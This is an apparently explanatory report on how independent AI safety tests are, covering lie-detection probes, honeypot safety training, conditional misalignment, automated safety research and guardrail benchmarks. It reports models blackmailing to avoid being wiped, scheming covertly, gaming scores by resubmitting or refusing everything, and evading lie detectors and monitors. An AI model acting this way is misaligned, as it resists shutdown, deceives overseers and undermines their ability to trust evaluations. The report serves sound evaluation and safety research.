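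They also tested some of the beliefs indirectly. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where its grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On these tasks, the models showed the expected belief about gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. A comparable model from Liars' Bench did so in 49%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

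The detectors that use activations or answer probabilities all did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that a detector doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
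| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was near chance because its threshold, set on ordinary chats, no longer suited the data. Cooney and colleagues had also chosen each detector's layer and other settings on separate samples from Varied Deception. The detectors were therefore tuned for the testbed that produced the prompted-lie scores, which may explain a little of the drop.

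In another test, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, without any fine-tuning. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions were again near chance, at 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail to detect this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained version.

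GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the selection of responses favoured it, since every lie that was kept came with reasoning that revealed what the lying model believed. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.53 on prompted lies from Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. A model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning could presumably evade detection too.

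The study also casts doubt on earlier tests that used Llama-3.3-70B as the lying model. Without any special training, Llama confessed to each of four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. When a model is so unreliable about itself, a detector's successes and failures are both hard to interpret.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods. Nobody trained the 13 models to evade the detectors, so a model under pressure to do so might be harder to catch.

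### High-stakes probes and their test data

Probes can transfer much better when the property they detect is visible in the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. These conversations can be labelled from their text, without knowing what the model believes.

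GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. Its first attempts relied too heavily on certain words, so McKenzie and colleagues had it first invent situations, then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor". They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and records of software tool use.

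The average AUROC on these datasets was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and the probes used about a millionth of the compute. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. It also had some obvious weaknesses. For example, it classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency".

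The test was only partly independent of the training data. Its conversations came from outside the project, but GPT-4o, which had written and scored the training data, also labelled the test data. A probe could therefore do well by learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. However, human annotators agreed substantially with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes more than they agreed with one another.

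McKenzie and colleagues also discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or was unsure about. This makes the labels more reliable and the test easier. Suppose 60% of conversations are clear and 40% ambiguous, and a probe is right on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy would be 95% if tested only on the clear conversations, but 81% on all of them.

Each dataset was then balanced so that half the conversations were high-stakes. Balancing has no systematic effect on AUROC, but a smaller share of flags is correct when high-stakes conversations are rarer. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, only about 30% of the probe's flags would be correct at the reported rates.

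McKenzie and colleagues used the development parts of four of the datasets to choose among six types of probe. Mental Health and Aya Redteaming had no development part, so they are the more independent tests. The chosen probe averaged above 0.95 on the development parts and above 0.91 on the test parts. Only the test average includes Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, so the difference between these averages is not a clean measure of the reuse gap.

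Despite these limitations, the probe mostly worked on real text that differed greatly from its training data. This is evidence that it transfers to new topics and formats under GPT-4o's definition of high stakes. It is weaker evidence that the probe would work on ambiguous conversations or for an organisation that defines the term differently.

### When one kind of data covers another

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) helps explain why some probes transfer better than others. It compares probes for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each property has four to six kinds of conversation, 14 in total. Most of the harmful-reply datasets and all of the instruction datasets pair each prompt with a good and a bad reply,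 so a probe that detects only the topic would score at chance.

Checkervarty trained a probe to detect a property in one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds, first with conversations generated by language models and then with real samples from existing datasets.

| Property | Kinds of conversation | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|
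| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer was weaker on the real samples for every property, so a developer who tests only on generated data will probably overestimate transfer. The three properties ranked in the same order on real and generated data. High-stakes situations apparently share something a probe can use, whereas a reply can fail to follow an instruction in ways that have little in common, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document.

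Poor transfer raises the amount of training data needed. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUROC on other kinds. Checkervarty estimates how many samples from a mixed set are worth one sample of the kind being tested:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With perfect transfer (T = 1), samples of any kind help and R is 1. If transfer is at chance (T = 0.5), only samples of the right kind help and R equals K. For the real samples, the formula gives an R of about 1.8 for high-stakes situations (measured value 1.5), 2.5 for harmful replies (measured value 2.5) and 5.1 for instructions (measured value 4.7). Estimates for individual datasets were less accurate, but 12 of the 14 were within a factor of two of the measured value.

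Checkervarty did not test lies, but Hopkins and colleagues' results look more like the results for instructions than those for high-stakes situations. If the same pattern holds for lies, a detector needs examples of every kind of lie it is supposed to catch, and its score on familiar kinds does little to predict its score on a new kind.

The study also shows how knowledge of a test can raise the score even when no test item enters the training data. Checkervarty had four language models generate training data from two prompts, one that described only the property and one that also described the kinds of conversation in the test. With 590 training samples, the extra description raised the average AUROC from about 0.88 to 0.93 for high-stakes situations and from 0.71 to 0.84 for instructions. A developer who knows what an auditor's dataset looks like could raise a score in the same way. Even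 the probes trained on data from the basic prompt benefited somewhat from the test sources, because Checkervarty used separate samples from those sources to decide when to stop training.

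## Evidence from safety training of the models themselves

Checkervarty's probes scored higher when their training data came from a description of the test. The same can happen when developers train a language model to behave safely. If they generate scenarios that resemble the test and fine-tune the model on its own good responses to them, its score can improve a great deal even though the training data contains no test items. The model may still behave badly in situations that don't resemble the test.

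*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and checks the result on a separate test. The training was meant to stop the model from acting unethically in "honeypots", fictional workplaces in which it has a goal, tools such as email, and an unethical way to reach the goal. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns that a man is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. In another it can sabotage research, and in a third it can frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

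The failure was a case of poor transfer. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting the model reverted to what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in the research scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

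### Training on similar scenarios

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, including some in which an AI could sabotage a competing system to avoid being shut down. A language model then discarded every response in which the assistant took the unethical option. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the remaining transcripts, about 10,000 in total. Although every training example showed an assistant refusing a similar unethical option, the model's average rate of misbehaviour on the three real honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

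The quality of the responses mattered more. In the next version, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its responses, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong, whereas the old ones often ignored it. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

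The most efficient dataset did not resemble the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. For example, a user who protects a power grid against hackers asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks and says that the grid's staff and leadership should set the limit. Nobody threatens the assistant, and it takes no action itself.

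| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also describe the last result as zero. The amount of data does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because a partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results.

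The model trained on advice did best overall on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Training on scenarios like the honeypots "did not improve performance" on this assessment, even though it had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots.

### What a good score means after training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test distribution makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. The honeypots were useful because blackmail was a sign of a wider problem. A model that resisted blackmail without being trained on the honeypots had probably learned something that would also help in other situations.

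A hypothetical example shows how much information the test can lose. Suppose half of all attempts at safety training fix the wider problem, and 95% of the fixed models pass the honeypots, compared with 20% of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a model is fixed from 50% to 83%. But if the developer trains every model on scenarios similar to the honeypots, so that 90% of the unfixed models also pass, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

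Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the honeypots, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this training, so its perfect score is more informative.

Kutasov and colleagues support their warning by comparing these models. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. This fits their explanation, but other differences between the models could also explain it, and Anthropic changed several parts of its safety training at about the same time. Sonnet 4.5 may also have behaved better on tests partly because it recognised that it was being tested, as Pan argues in a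 post on the Alignment Forum.

Kutasov and colleagues do consider training on the target distribution sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. If a certain string of characters in a prompt always jailbreaks the model, examples with that string cover nearly the whole fault, so the test can miss little. The developer would still need new examples to find out whether the model has learned to resist the jailbreak or only the wordings used in training.

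### How independent was the second test?

The same company designed the training, the honeypots and the alignment assessment. If its researchers overlooked a kind of misbehaviour, all three could omit it, as happened with AgentTrust's rules and scenarios. The assessment was also an older version, and the comparison of datasets used only Claude Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may work differently on larger models or at other companies.

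Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that success at training a model and success at assessing it may be less independent than one would hope. If Mythos Preview had been misaligned after training, that would be a reason to expect the assessment to be less reliable than other evidence suggests.

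The honeypots were not fully independent of the advice dataset either. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the honeypots, so they tuned on that test even though they did not train on anything like it. The process that generated the advice also began with a summary of the problem, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. Still, luck in picking the best dataset can't plausibly explain a fall from 22% to 1%. The common worry that a model saw the test scenario during pretraining does not apply here, because Anthropic had finished pretraining the models before it published the original blackmail study.

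Dissimilarity to the test may not be the only reason the advice worked. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training and worse than with the plain honeypot responses. The similar scenarios apparently were not rewritten in this way, so the advice dataset's advantage on the alignment assessment may come partly from better responses. A fairer comparison would be to rewrite both datasets in the same way and then test both models on the assessment.

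Even a perfect score on every existing test doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the tests don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful autonomous actions that their evaluations don't detect. Anthropic later explored a broad range of other simulated workplaces and described new failures by AI agents, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

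### Does training on principles transfer more reliably?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than demonstrations alone. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of this material, none of which was about the honeypots, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good responses. That experiment used only training tasks aimed at preventing harm, so it does not show whether the benefit would last if other rewards encouraged different behaviour.

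Anthropic reports a similar result for a method that trains a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning. After this step, fine-tuning on simple single-turn conversations could improve behaviour on complex tasks that involve tools.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports less encouraging results for this kind of early training. The training helped under favourable conditions but generalised inconsistently to behaviours that the developers could not demonstrate directly. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned. The experiments mainly used one fairly simple setting, with a single training run for most conditions, so they do not show how often the method fails, but they make it unsafe to assume, without testing, that training on principles transfers well.

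A project that trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against scheming, meaning covertly pursuing their own aims, also had partial success. Both models reason in writing before they answer. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of safety research, covert actions persisted in 5 of 26 evaluations for o3 and 4 of 26 for o4-mini. The models sometimes cited their safety rules incorrectly to justify breaking them.

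### Safe in chat and unsafe in code

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a case from outside Anthropic in which chat training repaired a model mainly in chats. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code were already known to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

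After the repair, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer on the standard test, which asks eight open questions such as how to make money quickly. But when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, 0.41% were misaligned. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three training runs), and they were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

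The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad data in one training set. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the same questions included the Python instruction. A developer who tested the model only on the ordinary questions would have approved it.

In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, one in five for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

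Dubiński and colleagues planted these faults and describe their setup as small-scale and artificial. Real training data are far more varied, and a developer may not know which part caused a fault. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the researchers could find the hidden misbehaviour only by adding cues from training data they had written or chosen. An outside auditor who has never seen the data would have to guess the cue.

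An independent dataset can miss a fault because it is too different from the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found this pattern even when all the training examples showed good behaviour. Fine-tuning four small models on such examples increased misbehaviour on tests in the same domain as the examples, but tests in other domains and broad alignment benchmarks mostly showed no considerable increase. Developers need some tests close to the training data to detect this kind of damage, and others far from it to check whether improvements transfer.

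### How the automated researchers' tests were separated

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents tune safety training to benchmarks on a much larger scale. The study comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, so it is not independent of Anthropic, but it separates its tests more carefully than most work of this kind. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults, one at a time, in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They made 1,601 attempts, each a new training method.

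The main experiment used tests in three different ways. For jailbreaks, they were as follows:

| Test | Feedback to the agents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench | Scores after each attempt, but no test items | Guiding the search |
| StrongREJECT | None | Choosing among the leading methods |
| Petri | None | Final test |

Petri is an automated audit. A language model invents conversations meant to provoke a particular fault, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles.

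Chen and colleagues kept the held-out benchmark under a separate user account, where the agents could not read it. A second model checked the agents' code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data. To discourage agents from improving the score on one benchmark at the expense of the others, they used a geometric mean as the overall score. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then multiplied the n shares together and took the nth root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

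The best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for the final test beat the untrained models on almost all the Petri audits. Since neither the agents nor the researchers used Petri to select these methods, its results are the study's cleanest evidence that the improvements transferred.

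Some of the held-out benchmarks were closer than others to the ones the agents optimised. For prompt injection, the agents optimised scores on Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust, and the held-out test was InjecAgent, in which the attacks arrive through software tools. For power-seeking, the agents optimised scores on games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures, and the held-out test used different games from the same benchmark, which makes it closer to a held-out split than to an independent dataset.

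### Optimising one benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also had agents optimise for a single benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two parts of Tensor Trust, which the agents had not optimised for this time, it closed 2.0% of one gap and made the other 11.9% worse.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had the same outcome. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for one benchmark and improved its score on it. But when Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three other measures of refusal, the average change was within 3 percentage points of zero. The agents had never seen a test item, so seeing the scores was enough to lead them to methods that didn't generalise beyond one benchmark.

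Refusing everything was an easy way to get a high score. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases across the experiment, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts. Without that check, the agents could have reported a large safety improvement for a nearly useless model.

For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on four methods from different positions in the ranking. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean better behaviour on the audit.

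| Method's position in the ranking | Petri rating, deception | Petri rating, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement on the audit came in the first half of the ranking, and for deception the top-ranked method was no better than the middling one. This might mean that later attempts mainly fitted the benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues had only four methods for each fault, so they can't tell whether the benefits stop or continue more slowly. The middling methods may also have been close to the best that half an hour of training can achieve.

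A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation, a clear case of the best-of-many-variants problem. Ten attempts imitated a benchmark's format in the training data. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

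Chen and colleagues did not keep the tests separate in their most ambitious experiment, which used Petri audits for both optimisation and evaluation. They chose these audits over public benchmarks because companies already use frontier models as agents, whose misbehaviour could be catastrophic. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72%. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten faults they measured. The comparison also probably makes the experimental model look closer to the released one than it is, because the experimental model was selected for its Petri score, while Anthropic trained the released one for many other purposes.

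## How independent tests are built and kept independent

Chen and colleagues' jailbreak results are easier to trust than their results for Opus 4.8, because for jailbreaks they set aside a final test that nobody used during the search. A test of a finished product takes similar planning, and a mistake at any one step can invalidate the result. The evaluator freezes the system and its threshold, obtains data from an outside source, removes items the system has trained on, maps the dataset's labels to the system's, runs the test once, and reports the result for every dataset.

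Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) went through these steps in *Baszta* and were unusually open about what went wrong. Baszta, a small guardrail classifier from the Polish company Billennium, flags Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The developers compared it with Sójka, an open classifier of about the same size with the same five categories.

### Fixing the system and its threshold

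Górski and colleagues first compared the two classifiers on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts. Baszta had an average F1 of 0.699 over the five categories, and Sójka had 0.619. But they had fitted Baszta's thresholds on part of this benchmark and left Sójka's at the default of 0.5. When they fitted both the same way, Sójka scored 0.782 and Baszta 0.712. Neither lead is reliable, because only four of the prompts are labelled vulgar and that category counts for a fifth of the average.

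Fitting thresholds on Gadzi Język also made Baszta unusable. The benchmark contains no harmless text, so the fitting did not penalize false alarms on such text, and the best threshold for crime was 0.025. At that setting Baszta flagged every harmless text as crime. Górski and colleagues then refitted the thresholds on a mixed set that included harmless text. Baszta flagged 5.5% of harmless texts with the new thresholds, but its F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496. They kept the refitted thresholds for all the outside benchmarks and fitted Sójka's thresholds on the same mixed set.

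Testers also need to fix any safety policy a classifier uses, not just the threshold. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares classifiers from several companies. Some of the classifiers are designed to use a safety policy supplied by the customer. Artificial Analysis wrote these policies itself and used them unchanged on every dataset. The classifiers might have ranked differently with different policies.

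It also matters whether the evaluator tests a bare model or a whole product. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces Artificial Analysis' Safety Index. The company tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifier, to imitate what an attacker would face. But a business that plans to run an open-weight model behind a guardrail can't tell its own risk from the score.

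### Outside data and the overlap check

Górski and colleagues picked six public Polish benchmarks written by others. They describe the benchmarks as chosen by neither system's developers, which is true of Sójka's developers but not quite true of Górski and colleagues, since they made the selection. They also name four datasets they left out and give reasons, such as a task that doesn't fit the five categories, so readers can at least see where they had a choice.

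Next they searched Baszta's training data for each benchmark's texts.

| Benchmark | Items | Found in the training data | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | none |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | none |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | 851 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | 3,815 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 1,725 | 0 | 1,725 |

PL-Guard seemed like the ideal test because people had labelled it by hand and it included 200 harmless texts. Those qualities also made it attractive as training data, and the developers added its test items to the training set without noticing that it was then no longer an independent test. Baszta's F1 for telling harmful from harmless text was 0.997 on PL-Guard and 0.562 on PolyGuard-PL, and without the check the developers could have published the higher score in good faith.

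Górski and colleagues acknowledge that the check has limits. They converted every text to lower case, evened out the spacing and looked for identical texts, so the check would miss a copy that was translated or lacked a single comma. Gadzi Język, for example, comes from an English collection of harmful requests, and a model trained on the English originals would pass the check.

A benchmark can still share a source with the training data after copied texts are removed. KLEJ CBD comes from a collection of Polish cyberbullying texts that also supplied training data, so its 851 remaining texts are more like a held-out split than an independent dataset. Some of Baszta's training data also came from BAN-PL. HateCheck-PL and PolyGuard-PL are the only benchmarks whose sources don't appear among the training data.

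An outside evaluator can rarely check what a system was trained on. Górski and colleagues also ran other developers' classifiers on the same benchmarks, but could not check their training data. The safest alternative is to write new test items after the developers have frozen the system, since it can't have been trained on text that didn't exist yet.

### Matching the labels

A benchmark's definition of "harmful" seldom matches the tested system's exactly. BAN-PL consists of posts from a Polish social media site, labeled by whether moderators removed them. Many of the posts that stayed up are full of profanity. Baszta flagged 85.5% of these, but only 5.5% of ordinary harmless text at the same thresholds.

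Górski and colleagues decided against excluding BAN-PL as badly labelled because Sójka flagged only 23.0% of the posts that stayed up and also had the higher F1, so a classifier evidently can do well on this task. Evaluators can fairly exclude a dataset for mismatched labels before the test, but if they do so after a bad result, they are choosing datasets by their scores.

After choosing a dataset, the evaluator has to decide which of the system's outputs count as a flag. HateCheck-PL contains hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. If only Baszta's hate flag counts, its F1 is 0.644 and it flags 33.4% of the harmless sentences. If any of its five flags counts, its F1 rises to 0.710, but it flags 57.8% of the harmless sentences.

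Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, so evaluators must decide how to count "controversial". For the small version that Górski and colleagues tested, counting it as unsafe rather than safe raises F1 on BAN-PL from 0.263 to 0.623 and the false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. Either choice is defensible, but an evaluator who makes it after seeing both results has tuned the test, so evaluators should record their choice before the run.

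### Running once and reporting every dataset

Górski and colleagues did no tuning on the four remaining benchmarks, and published all the results.

| Benchmark | What the label records | F1, Baszta | F1, Sójka | False-positive rate, Baszta | False-positive rate, Sójka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD | Cyberbullying | 0.671 | 0.438 | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| BAN-PL | Removal by a moderator | 0.667 | 0.754 | 85.5% | 23.0% |
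| PolyGuard-PL | Harmful prompt | 0.562 | 0.475 | 35.7% | 19.7% |
| HateCheck-PL | Hate speech | 0.644 | 0.767 | 33.4% | 66.1% |

Baszta and Sójka each have the higher F1 on two benchmarks. An average would have hidden this split and put Baszta ahead by about 3 points, or about 7 without BAN-PL. Baszta's largest win is on KLEJ CBD, and it had trained on data from the same source. On the two benchmarks from new sources, each system wins once, and Sójka's win on HateCheck-PL comes from flagging two thirds of the harmless sentences.

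The developers also report that HerBERT-PL-Guard, another classifier of the same size, had a higher F1 than Baszta on three of the four benchmarks when a flag in any category counted as a detection.

Once developers act on a test's results, the test is no longer independent for the next version. HateCheck-PL showed that Baszta often missed hate speech when writers put spaces between letters. Górski and colleagues responded by adding a step that undoes such disguises, and measured its effect using Gadzi Język. This was a sensible use of the test, but a later version's score on HateCheck-PL would partly reflect that tuning.

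### Independence of the grader

When a language model grades free text or an agent's actions, the grader needs to be independent too. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the verdicts of a grader that approves dangerous actions if the agent first claims to have considered the risks. The agent learns to make this claim every time, but acts safely on only 60 of 100 test tasks. The grader used in training approves all 100, while a grader without this weakness approves only those 60.

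Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, guarded against this by swapping graders. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and a safe agent has to avoid deleting important ones.

Two language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, separately graded thousands of attempts for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3. For each grader, Plaut paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring attempt. Plaut tested each model with the grader whose scores hadn't been used to train it. Each training run used half the tasks, and the test used the other half.

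On average, 84% of the improvement from safety training remained after a second round of training that targeted only helpfulness. Because the graders were swapped, a habit that pleased only one of them can't explain this result.

The two graders were only partly independent. Both worked from the same instructions and the same prepared list of risks for each task, so they could easily overlook the same danger. The same small language model simulated the tools in training and testing, and all the tasks came from one benchmark. Plaut therefore shows that the improvement wasn't specific to one grader, but not that it would carry over to tasks from another source. McKenzie and colleagues instead used conversations from outside sources, but their labels came from GPT-4o, which had also scored the training data.

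Another approach is to use several graders. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of requests related to national security and public safety, uses a panel of language models and a separate checklist for each prompt. A panel is harder to fool than a single grader unless its members make the same mistakes.

### Ways to protect a test

A public benchmark is easy to check but also easy to train on, so evaluators who want to reuse a test usually keep at least part of it private. Fortress has over 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. Outsiders can inspect the public prompts for errors, and evaluators can use the private ones to check for contamination. A model that does much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones has probably trained on the public ones.

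AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives developers a set of practice prompts but bases the official score on a hidden set. This limits the reuse gap, because developers can't tune directly on the hidden prompts. It does less to limit the source gap, because if both sets come from the same process, a model trained on the practice prompts can do well on the hidden ones without handling other kinds of request any better, much as Anthropic's model did after training on scenarios like the honeypots.

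Replacing test prompts regularly makes old leaks less useful. Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, gets new attacks from public competitions. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a competition in November 2026, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. The participants could adjust their attacks to the defences they met, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. However, scores from different editions of a test aren't comparable unless the evaluator runs the old models again, and developers sometimes withdraw old models.

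An outside tester can also commit to a method before seeing results. SecureIQLab, which tests security products, published its plan for testing AI firewalls (filters between users and a language model) in March 2026, a month before testing was due to begin. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) lists 32 scenarios, eight of which check whether the firewall blocks harmless material such as quoted attacks or text in several languages.

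Committing to criteria in public makes it hard to change them in favour of a particular vendor, but it also tells vendors what to prepare for. Checkervarty's probes improved when their training data came from a description of the test, and a vendor could use a published plan in the same way.

### How private items leak

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. The developer might then train on the prompts, even by accident. For example, its safety team might find a clever jailbreak while reviewing suspicious traffic and add it to the training data without knowing that it came from a benchmark. A contract can forbid storing the prompts, but the evaluator usually can't verify that the developer complies.

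Open-weight models don't have this problem, because the evaluator can run them on its own computers. If the evaluator reuses private items for years, closed models may therefore gain an advantage over open ones that has nothing to do with safety in general.

Scores also reveal information about a test, even if nobody sees the items. Suppose a developer submits two versions of a model to a hidden test of 100 prompts, and the only difference is that the second version refuses all questions about fertiliser. If the score rises from 81 to 84, the test must contain at least three harmful questions about fertiliser that the first version answered. The developer can repeat this with other topics and gradually learn what the test covers. Chen and colleagues' agents also received only scores when they tuned to a single benchmark.

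Trackers that test each model once, on release, reveal much less about the test set than services that let developers submit as often as they like. An evaluator can also reveal less by rounding scores or limiting submissions.

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in test items that are kept secret. Cooney and colleagues could question the labels in Liars' Bench only because they had the questions and the answer key. With a private test, the public has to trust the evaluator's labels and its judgement about which harms to include. Publishing items after they are removed from the test would allow some checking, but only after people had relied on the scores.

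### Who runs the public trackers

Three organisations started publishing safety comparisons of leading models in 2026. They differ in how far they depend on the companies they test.

Gray Swan's own researchers write the benchmarks for its tracker, run them on new models and keep the items private. By December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It shows large differences between developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch reporting, adds that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

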